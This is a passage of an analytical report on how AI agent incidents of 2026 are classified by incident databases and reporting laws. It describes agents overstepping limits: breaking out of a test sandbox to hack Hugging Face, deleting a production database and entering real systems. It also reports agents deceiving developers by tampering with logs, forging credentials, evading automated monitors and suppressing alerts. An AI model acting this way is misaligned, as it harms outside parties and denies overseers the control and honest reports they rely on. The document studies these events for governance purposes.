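One defense of Mythos 5 is that its prompt was false and much of its training took place in simulations, where concluding that a website was fake was usually correct. Anthropic thinks this may have biased its models toward assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. But that bias does not explain why Mythos 5 acknowledged more danger in private, or why its actions stayed the same when clear signs of a real network changed what it wrote.

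Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This handles agents that conveniently believe they are in a simulation, but it largely drops the requirement that the agent knew what it was doing. The result is close to the authorization test. Recklessness is probably a better compromise. An agent would cross the line if it had strong signs that it was harming outsiders and carried on without checking. That covers Mythos 5 and OpenAI's agents, but not an agent that couldn't reasonably have told the real world from a simulation.

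Even so, people can lose control of software that has no knowledge of what it is doing. Robert Morris, for example, could not stop his worm from crashing other people's computers. Asking what a model knew and pursued helps people decide whether to trust it again, but it cannot be the whole definition of losing control.

### What investigators can establish afterwards

How much an investigator can say about an agent's knowledge and aims depends mostly on access.

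| Criterion | What the investigator needs | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | A log of the agent's actions | High |
| Intent to enter a system | The log, and preferably the chain of thought | Fairly high |
| Knowledge of a limit | The instructions and the chain of thought | Fairly high if the agent wrote the limit down; low if it wrote nothing or claimed the opposite |
| Recklessness | The model itself, to rerun decisions with edited evidence | Moderate |
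| Whether a stated belief was sincere | All of the above, and the model's activations | Low |

A victim normally has only the log. Hugging Face could see that something was working persistently toward its private data, but not whether the intruder knew that it was out of bounds. METR also had the AI's reasoning, so it could say something about what the AI knew. Only Anthropic and AISI ran experiments relevant to recklessness, and Anthropic was judging its own models.

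METR's review of Anthropic's incidents was to run for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. METR (2026) released an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but it concerns the model's ability to do AI research. AISI's experiments support Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5, but the results for Opus 4.7 and the internal model still depend on Anthropic's own account.

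## How incident databases sort the same events, and where the tests disagree

Few investigators get the access that METR and Anthropic had. The people who run AI incident databases mostly work from news stories and social media posts, which seldom reveal an agent's instructions, let alone what it knew. They still have to decide which events to include and what caused them, and others quote their totals.

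### The OECD's monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that finds AI incidents in the news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates human rights or certain legal duties, or damages property, communities or the environment. If such harm could plausibly happen but hasn't, the event is a hazard.

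This definition leaves out most of what the five tests cover. An event qualifies once somebody suffers harm, whether a thief used an agent or the agent itself made a mistake. The monitor's entries have fields for the type of harm, the industry and the people affected, but none for who directed the AI or whether anyone intended the result.

The OECD uses software to classify events. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day picks out events that involve AI, and OpenAI's language models sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then label the individual articles, and if the labels differ, the most common one is used. The OECD does not independently verify the articles, and its methodology gives no figure for how often the models' labels match those of human coders. OpenAI's models also help to classify events at OpenAI. This is not evidence of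 bias, but the OECD could check for bias by giving the same stories to another company's model.

### Why the monitor called the Hugging Face break-in an incident

Each entry in the monitor includes a machine-written reason for its label. The reason in OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* is that a "malfunction during testing" led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face's infrastructure, which "qualifies as disruption of critical infrastructure". The entry also describes the agents' escape as a failure of control and containment.

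The label is probably right, but the reasoning is poor. Critical infrastructure usually means things such as power grids and hospitals. Many AI developers depend on Hugging Face, but few people would call it critical infrastructure. The category also requires a disruption, and the agents mainly copied code and credentials. Damage to property would have fit better, and the same entry lists the harms as economic or property-related and reputational.

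"Malfunction" is also doubtful, since the agents were doing roughly what their training had rewarded. The label doesn't depend on that word, though, because the definition also covers the use of an AI system, so the break-in would still have been an incident if a criminal had ordered it. The software-generated remark about a failure of control is incidental, because the definition doesn't mention control. Nor does the remark establish that the OECD thinks OpenAI lost control of its agents, since a notice on the page says the information does not represent the organization's official views.

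The monitor's choice of category looks arbitrary when compared with its treatment of another case. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the entire production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. The monitor classifies this event as harm to property and communities, although it filed an event with no reported outage under infrastructure.

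Security agencies have an easier task. CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the European Union's institutions, describes the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July as models gaining "unauthorised access" to organizations' production systems. That description depends only on whether the victims gave permission, so it holds whichever of the five tests you use.

### Human editors and the MIT taxonomy

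People, not software, decide what goes into the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and researchers can add to. Its editors' guide defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm "to people, property, or the environment where an AI system is implicated". The database's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) explains that the founders rejected the words "accident" and "malfunction" because they would have left out intended harms.

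The AI Incident Database's editors do not try to settle every factual claim, and their titles often use "reportedly" and "allegedly". Its *ExploitGym* entry lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and lists both companies among the parties harmed. This is sensible, since OpenAI was responsible for the agents, which also took over OpenAI's own systems.

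Labels for cause and intent are optional in the AI Incident Database. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe two sets of labels that outside experts have applied to some entries. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies harms. The other records a system's goals, methods and technical failures, and lets coders mark a cause as known or likely. When the paper was written, the two sets covered 214 and 188 of more than 750 incidents. Paeth and colleagues consider some uncertainty about causes unavoidable because the public reports are incomplete.

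Even basic facts can be missing from incident records. An older version of the Georgetown labels in the AI Incident Database has a field for probable intent and another for whether harm happened or was narrowly avoided. Coders marked 41 incidents as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that uses language models to classify every incident in the same database. Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. According to MIT, about half of the incidents were intentional and 2% happened before deployment.

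Neither figure is very informative about agents. The largest group of incidents involves malicious people, mostly fraudsters, so "intentional" usually refers to a person using a fake video. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, often of unreleased models, so many of them fall in the 2% that the tracker covers worst. The intent field would also be hard to fill in for the Hugging Face break-in, because one field cannot record that the agents intended to enter the company's servers but probably did not intend to hurt it.

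MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) measured how consistently people and models apply the labels. Two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity of harm was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. All eight language models tested matched the final causal labels better than the experts had originally matched each other.

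That is less impressive than it sounds, because agreed labels are easier to match than another expert's labels. Suppose two experts disagree on three labels out of ten and settle each dispute in favor of one or the other. On average, they will then match the agreed labels more often than they matched each other. The sample was also tiny, and MIT chose the incidents to cover different kinds of risk, not to include hard cases about control.

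### Vienna and the Observatory

The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database covers only autonomous agents. In *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, Mawson (2026) lists its incident types as unauthorized deletions of files and databases, intrusions, financial transactions, and agents interfering with their shutdown controls. These resemble violations of the authorization test, but Mawson does not explain how a case qualifies, who codes it, or whether the coders record intent or check that they agree with one another. Without those details, the database's incident total is hard to interpret.

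The UK's AISI funds the Loss of Control Observatory, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the observatory's method. The researchers look for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behavior, which can be misaligned without being covert.

They collect posts on the social network X that include a screenshot or a link to a conversation with an AI. One language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the rest from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence. They count the posts that score at least 5, after software merges those about the same event. Claude must default to "mundane error" when in doubt and give a zero if the user deliberately provoked the behavior. It also rates misalignment and covertness separately.

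Two human experts scored 52 posts with an agreement of 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their combined judgment was 0.77. Both figures are good, though the combined judgment is again easier to match than a single expert's.

The Observatory's rules nearly combine two of the tests. They exclude misuse, as the direction test does, and honest mistakes, as the knowledge and aim test does. They also exclude experiments. If the researchers still followed these rules in July, their count that month left out the attack on Hugging Face, the largest known event of its kind.

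METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes the opposite approach and includes experiments, except tests designed to provoke misbehavior. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 18 of them from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR grades overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) separately from deception. A Claude model does the final scoring, as it does for the Observatory.

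### Thirty incidents or three hundred

| Database | Count | What one entry is | What the count depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | About 18,100 incidents and hazards by October 2026 | A cluster of news stories about an event | What journalists cover |
| AI Incident Database | 148 new entries, May to July 2026 | An event or connected episode | What the editors research |
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | 30, from 2022 to October 2026 | An incident involving an autonomous agent | Unclear |
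| Loss of Control Observatory | More than 300 in July 2026 | Apparent scheming or related behavior, posted on X | How many users notice and post |
| METR's list | 44 | An agent acting clearly against a user's intention | What companies disclose and METR finds interesting |

The Observatory found ten times as many incidents in one month as the Vienna database lists for nearly five years, but both counts could be accurate because they cover different things.

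The Observatory's incident count depends heavily on its scoring threshold. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it found 698 incidents, of which 516 scored exactly 5. Requiring a 6 would have reduced the count to 182, and requiring a 7, defined as strong evidence of something that would concern a sceptical expert, would have reduced it to 30.

Bollinger and colleagues use both a high and a low count in one paper. They note that the Observatory has documented "hundreds of real-world incidents", but also that nobody has been able to test their detection methods on a real loss of control, because none has been confirmed. The first count uses the Observatory's broad definition, and the second a much narrower one.

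The July figure does show that people doing ordinary work with AI fairly often see it get around their instructions. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, mostly posted by software developers, and that most did no significant harm. The figure cannot be converted to a rate, because nobody knows how many times agents did the same kinds of work without trouble.

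It is harder to tell whether the trend is real. In the Observatory's first five months, monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more people complaining doesn't fully explain the increase. It could still be due to more people using agents or posting better evidence. The near doubling from June to July 2026 is especially hard to interpret because the news about Hugging Face broke in mid-July and may have made people more willing to post their own stories.

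If its entries are sound, the Vienna count can prove that at least 30 such events have happened, but not that they are rare. Small collections also reflect their editors' interests. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns that the AI Incident Database gained a large group of entries about Kosovo because he had decided to search the local press there. Only 11 of the 148 new entries concerned agents, cybersecurity and related misuse, but that share is weak evidence of how common such events were.

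Totals also depend on where one event stops and the next begins. The Observatory merged 112 posts about an agent that deleted a Meta researcher's emails into one incident, but counted six posts about Claude deleting data as six incidents because they came from different users. The OECD's software logged the news of the Observatory's 300 incidents as a single incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

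The events at OpenAI raise the same problem. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* concerns a German programming wiki where agents apparently linked to OpenAI made thousands of edits, reportedly to coordinate with one another. The editors numbered it separately from the attack on Hugging Face. Counting by agent would give about 700 incidents for the attack alone, while counting by underlying cause might make the attack and the wiki edits a single incident.

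### Five tests on six cases

The table applies the tests to six cases. The containment test checks whether the event was a security failure, and the others check whether people lost control.

| Case | Direction | Recovery | Authorization | Containment | Knowledge and aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude Code, 2025 | No, misuse | No | Only if Anthropic's rules count | No sandbox to fail | No |
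| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some agents |
| Mythos 5's malicious package on PyPI | Yes | No | Yes, if unwritten limits count | Yes | Yes, if recklessness is enough |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Yes | No | Yes, if unwritten limits count | No, the sandbox held | Probably |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Yes | No | Yes, if unwritten limits count | No | Unclear |
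| Deletion of PocketOS's database | Yes | No | Yes, if unwritten limits count | Partly | Probably not |

Between zero and six of these cases count as loss of control, depending on the test. The direction test gives five, and the recovery test gives none. The authorization test gives one to six, depending on whose limits count and whether they must be in writing. The knowledge and aim test gives one to three.

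For the espionage campaign, the tests disagree only on whether the spies or Anthropic should count as Claude's operator. Under the knowledge and aim test, the answer is "no" because the spies lied to Claude about the work.

The tests agree most closely on the attack on Hugging Face. Only the recovery test gives a different result, because OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped the agents.

Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into real software in two different tests. The containment test separates the two cases because Anthropic had left the internet open by mistake, while AISI had opened it on purpose. That difference helps an engineer decide what to fix, but it isn't evidence about the model. The knowledge and aim test gives a firmer answer for AISI's test because, in the rebuilt version, Mythos 5 often attacked despite acknowledging, when asked, that this would harm real people.

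The police tip is the weakest case, because the model may have thought that it was only producing an example.

The PocketOS agent apparently misread a routine task, which makes deliberate wrongdoing unlikely. Security specialists would still ask why it could reach the backups. The result of the recovery test is less clear than it appears in the table, because people could easily stop the agent but the company lost a significant amount of data. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition of loss of control includes being unable to reverse the results, so a permanent deletion comes closer to meeting it than the attack on Hugging Face does.

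Some of these disagreements would disappear if operators wrote clearer instructions. Three others would remain.

### Does regaining control cancel its loss?

Supporters of the recovery test treat loss of control as a condition that people cannot readily get out of. But drivers use the term for an event, even a temporary one. A woman who skids across two lanes and then straightens her car still lost control of it for three seconds.

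Evidence can show how long agents were beyond anyone's direction and how hard it was to stop them. OpenAI took nine days from the break-in to trace it to its own agents, and nine more to shut down the last version of its research model. Developers could learn more by running unannounced drills in which an agent misbehaves on a simulated network, and timing how long staff take to notice and then to stop it. If staff take days to notice but only minutes to stop the agent, developers can easily lose control without knowing it, but can also easily regain it. If the agent can resist or hide once people respond, the shutdown in July is weak evidence that later models could be stopped.

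Whether a loss of control that lasted nine days should count depends on what people want the label for, so no drill can determine it. An official deciding whether to cut off a data center's power needs to know whether control is missing now. An accident investigator wants a skid on record even if nobody crashed, because the next driver may not recover. Shaffer Shane and colleagues have the investigator's purpose in mind when they compare their work to near-miss reporting in aviation.

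### Does a false belief about the target excuse the agent?

Mythos 5 believed that its target was fake. Whether this belief should count in the model's favor depends partly on whether it explains the model's behavior. If it does, giving the model better information should change that behavior.

Anthropic's reruns had mixed results, because Mythos 5 gave up the upload only when it had conclusive evidence that the system was real. Anthropic could test the police tip the same way, by telling the model that a detective will read whatever it submits and seeing whether it still sends the form.

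It would also help to know how often models mistake real situations for tests in ordinary use. The false prompt partly excuses Mythos 5, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues found several posts from ordinary users in which a model's reasoning treated a real request as a test and adjusted its answer accordingly. A few screenshots from X are weak evidence, but if the mistake is common, accepting it as an excuse would also excuse harm to real customers.

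The remaining choice depends on the label's purpose. A developer deciding how to repair a model needs to separate honest mistakes from reckless ones, because better information may be enough to prevent the honest ones. The security firm whose database Mythos 5 entered doesn't need that distinction, because the model's belief that the firm was imaginary did not make the data any safer. A label meant to warn outsiders can therefore leave out the model's beliefs, as the OECD's definition does, but the Observatory has good reason to filter out mundane errors if it wants to learn about scheming.

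### Does a goal set by people make the means theirs?

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing its models as "hyperfocused" on the test and going to "extreme lengths" to solve it. One could conclude that OpenAI chose the goal, so the attack was OpenAI's act and no AI acted on its own.

The Observatory also includes a much smaller case. Eastern Eye reports that an Australian gym member's AI agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular morning class without the member's knowledge, which got the member a place. The agent later apologized but could not put the other person back.

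An investigator could find out whether the user expected this behavior, for example from earlier requests or from what the user did after learning of it. The investigator could also rerun the task with an added instruction, "Don't interfere with anyone else's booking." If the agent then waits its turn, the user could have directed it but left a gap in the instructions. If it still removes the other person, the user could not have directed it even by trying.

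The evidence on OpenAI's agents is mixed. Attacks became far rarer when the agents ran with the company's commercial software and instructions, but the agents at Hugging Face ignored a clear instruction.

Even with perfect evidence, people would disagree about the label if some wanted it to assign responsibility and others wanted it to describe control. The gym member may owe the other person an apology, and OpenAI may owe Hugging Face compensation, even though neither the gym member nor OpenAI chose the means. That doesn't imply that either was directing the agent at the time. A database could avoid much of this argument by recording who set the goal and who chose the means in separate fields. The spies of 2025 would appear in both fields because they picked the targets and approved each escalation, but OpenAI and the gym member would appear only in the first.

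## What the classification changes in reporting law

An entry in an incident database creates no obligations, but if an event fits a category in a reporting law, the company may have to report it to a government within days. Otherwise, the company usually doesn't have to disclose it. Lawmakers wrote most of these legal categories before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the attack is a good test of what they cover.

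### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a collection of AI laws, recognizes four kinds:

1. Theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, if somebody dies or is injured as a result.
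2. Harm that occurs because a "catastrophic risk" has become real.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model, again only if it kills or injures somebody.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

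The clause on weights applies only when someone is killed or injured, so it does not cover the break-in, which injured nobody. Even if the engineer at Northgate, the imaginary developer, sold a model's weights to a foreign government, Northgate would not have to report the theft under this clause until someone was killed or injured as a result.

For the clause on catastrophic risk to apply, the risk must be that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's agents met the second condition by carrying out a cyberattack and evading control, but the event was much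 too small to meet the first. Even $100 million in losses would be only a tenth of the $1 billion threshold.

SB 53 does not define loss of control. OpenAI lost control of its agents under the authorization test and kept it under the recovery test, but the choice of test doesn't matter under this law because nobody got hurt. Nobody is hurt when Northgate's model copies itself to a rented server either, so Northgate could spend weeks hunting for copies without having to report a loss of control.

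### The deception clause

That leaves the fourth clause, the only one that does not require actual harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) examines each element of that clause and finds all of them uncertain.

California's AI law has no general exclusion for safety evaluations. Only its deception clause mentions evaluations, and it exempts only those designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure hacking ability, so the exemption arguably does not apply, a view Arnold and Llerena share. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the question as simpler than it is when it reports that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

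The evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI is stronger now than it was in July. Agents tampered with logs and stole a key that let them forge administrator credentials and get past the controls on OpenAI's own systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports METR's finding that the agents got around automated checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, though they tried less hard to hide from people. OpenAI could answer that the log tampering was mostly aimed at an automatic grader, which is not a safety control, but that answer doesn't apply to the forged credentials.

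The hardest element is increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm in the definition. But the definition lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and the agents demonstrated both. The statute also does not specify a baseline for the increase. The element excludes very little if any improvement in hacking is enough, and almost everything if the agents must come close to causing $1 billion in damage.

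One could reasonably argue from the facts OpenAI and METR published in late August that the clause applied, though a court could easily disagree. The argument depends on what the agents did to OpenAI. The harm to Hugging Face matters only as evidence of the risk, because the clause protects a developer's ability to oversee its models, not third parties the models attack.

The clause resembles the knowledge and aim test and is hard to apply for the same reason. Only someone with the agents' transcripts can judge whether the agents were deceptive, and Arnold and Llerena object that reporting should produce this kind of information, not depend on it. The clause would also separate cases that look similar from outside. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to hide what they did, so those incidents would probably not qualify. Agents that suppress monitoring alerts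 during ordinary work, as OpenAI reported in October, come much closer to qualifying.

### California's decision

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that the law is not meant to make companies report "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

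That is true, but it does not settle whether this incident was reportable. Neither official discussed the deception clause in the remarks Mission Local quotes. Snow's remarks also came 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report and METR published its findings, although his office may have known more than the public did.

The critics mostly accept the state's reading and blame the law. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI said SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and obliged companies to do more to prevent "these sort of loss-of-control incidents". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI's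 leaders opposed SB 1047 but now want SB 53 strengthened.

Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Legislators would have to take up the definition of a critical safety incident themselves.

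The state would not have learned much from a report anyway. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Even OpenAI's preliminary, voluntary announcement of July 21 probably contained more than that. The developer has 15 days from discovery to report, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The reports are exempt from California's public records law.

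### Europe's deadlines

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which enforces the act's rules on such models. They must do so "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines in days. Most leading Western AI companies have signed the code, according to Euronews (2026), but Meta has not.

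The code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists loss of control and cyber offense separately among four systemic risks that companies must assess. But the reporting deadlines depend on the result of an incident, and loss of control is not one of the results that set a deadline.

| Deadline for the first report | What the model's involvement led to |
|---|---|
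| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration or self-exfiltration of weights |
| 10 days | A person's death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

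If Northgate could not shut down one of its models for a week, the code would set no reporting deadline unless one of the listed results followed. Northgate would have five days to report if the model copied its own weights to a rented server or if its engineer stole them. The direction test separates these two cases, but the code gives them the same deadline because it defines exfiltration as a transfer "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor".

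Under this arrangement, the first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the response, and the root-cause analysis can come later. A company can therefore report a cyberattack on the fifth day before deciding whether it lost control of the agent. Under California's deception clause, by contrast, it must assess the agent's methods and the risk they demonstrate before it knows whether it has to report anything.

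Misclassifying an incident can still change its reporting deadline. The OECD's software labeled the Hugging Face break-in a disruption of critical infrastructure. If that label had been correct and the disruption had been serious and irreversible, the first report would have been due in two days instead of five.

Under the code's glossary, an AI agent with a company password can also be an insider in its own right. The glossary defines insider threats as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to an organization's sensitive resources, and gives self-exfiltration as an example. American guidance leaves open whether an AI can be an insider, because CISA's definition refers only to "any person".

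The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Near misses have no reporting deadline. A company includes them only as supporting data when it reports a serious incident to which they seem connected, so a company with 50 near misses and no serious incident does not have to report any of them under these rules.

### Models that nobody has released

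The code is voluntary, so whether OpenAI was legally obliged to report the break-in depends on the AI Act. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the act's definition of a serious incident, which covers the two-day, ten-day and 15-day results in the table but does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The European Commission counts such breaches as serious incidents in its guidelines, but these are not binding (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). One could also argue that stealing private code is serious harm to property.

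A bigger obstacle is that the act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules because it happened during an internal test of an unreleased model. He considers this gap structural, since companies run their most demanding tests before release.

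But one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. DIGITAL SME, which represents smaller European technology companies, points out that its provider therefore had duties under the act. This is a good reply, although the research model powered about 95% of the agents involved. It would be odd if OpenAI's duty to report the whole attack depended on the remaining 5%.

The research model may not have been entirely exempt either. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a model comes under the act once a company builds it into a system and puts that system into service, even if only its own staff use it. The act exempts models that serve only scientific research, but the paper argues that this exemption is narrow. OpenAI staff were still making light use of one version of the research model in late July. Whether that counts as putting it into service would depend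 on what they were using it for.

A company that signed the code may have promised to report incidents that the act does not require it to report. Signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the code's introduction counts development before release as part of that lifecycle.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, think the break-in was reportable under the act but future incidents may not be. For example, if OpenAI had run the same test with only the research model, the argument for reporting based on GPT-5.6 Sol's release would not apply, even though the attack could have been just as bad.

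### What OpenAI told the European authorities

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May. They alleged that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI described the agents' activity as harmless and could not confirm the allegation.

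News reports conflict on whether OpenAI notified the EU that agents had used a German programming wiki as a message board. Euractiv reports that OpenAI did not notify the AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, who confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. Confirmation from a named official is the better evidence that a report exists. Without a date, however, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it promptly after the agents took over the wiki in the spring.

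Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incidents" narrowly. That reading would fit the text of the act, since neither the wiki incident nor the RubyGems one obviously involved serious harm to anyone.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office has since sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's first requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether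 companies run models in environments the models can't break out of, so the office evidently considers testing within its reach, though some lawyers think the research exemption excludes it.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as California. The deadline applies only to events that meet that definition, and Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly done so.

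No federal law clearly requires companies to report such events. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had filed visa applications on a live government website, a White House task force on AI declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a disclosure process. Federal agencies also published voluntary guidance that separates incidents in which an agent crosses its operator's controls from ordinary cybersecurity incidents. The task force's demand is not a statute, but a company that wants government contracts may find it hard to refuse.

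Members of Congress introduced two bills on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require some developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act, as revised, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. It had not become law as of early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

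### The victim's duties

The company that an agent breaks into may have to report the event too. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, and the EU's data protection law generally gives an organization 72 hours to notify its regulator of a breach of personal data that puts people at risk. These duties depend on what data the intruder obtained, regardless of whether the intruder was a criminal or an agent, or what the agent believed.

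Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by agents did not expose personal data, so these laws probably did not apply to them. Claude Opus 4.7's attack may be an exception, because the model downloaded user data in bulk. But a company cannot tell its users about a break-in that it has not noticed, and neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed theirs. In such cases, whether a victim can meet its obligations depends on how quickly the developer finds the incident and contacts the victim.

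### One event under every rule

The table shows how each rule would have applied to the attack on Hugging Face if all of them had been in force in July. In the table, the developer's deadlines run from July 20, when OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

| Rule | Label | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does it cover the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Injury, death or catastrophic harm; or deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | 15 days: August 4 | Office of Emergency Services | No, according to the state; arguable under the deception clause |
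| RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Critical safety incident | Essentially the same | 72 hours: July 23 | State authorities | As in California |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Death or serious harm; serious disruption of infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Disputed |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | A cyberattack or the exfiltration of weights | 5 days: July 25 | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Yes, for a signatory, if the breach was serious |
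| Breach-notification laws | Data breach | Exposure of personal data | Varies; 72 hours under EU law | Regulators and sometimes the people affected | Only if Hugging Face lost personal data |
| White House demand | Incident involving a developer's model | Not precisely defined | "Immediately" | Federal officials | Yes, but it is not a law |

Calling the attack a loss of control would not change the result in any row, because only the three state laws mention loss of control in their triggers, and there it matters only if somebody is hurt. But calling it a cybersecurity breach starts the five-day reporting period in Europe.

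All of the developer's deadlines start when it discovers an incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs can easily comply. If Anthropic's January incident had been reportable, a report in August, seven months later, would still have been on time. The EU code partly addresses this by telling companies to look for incidents in police reports, news stories, social media and incident databases, but none of those would have revealed a break-in that neither the company nor the victim had noticed.

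### Reporting near misses and internal use

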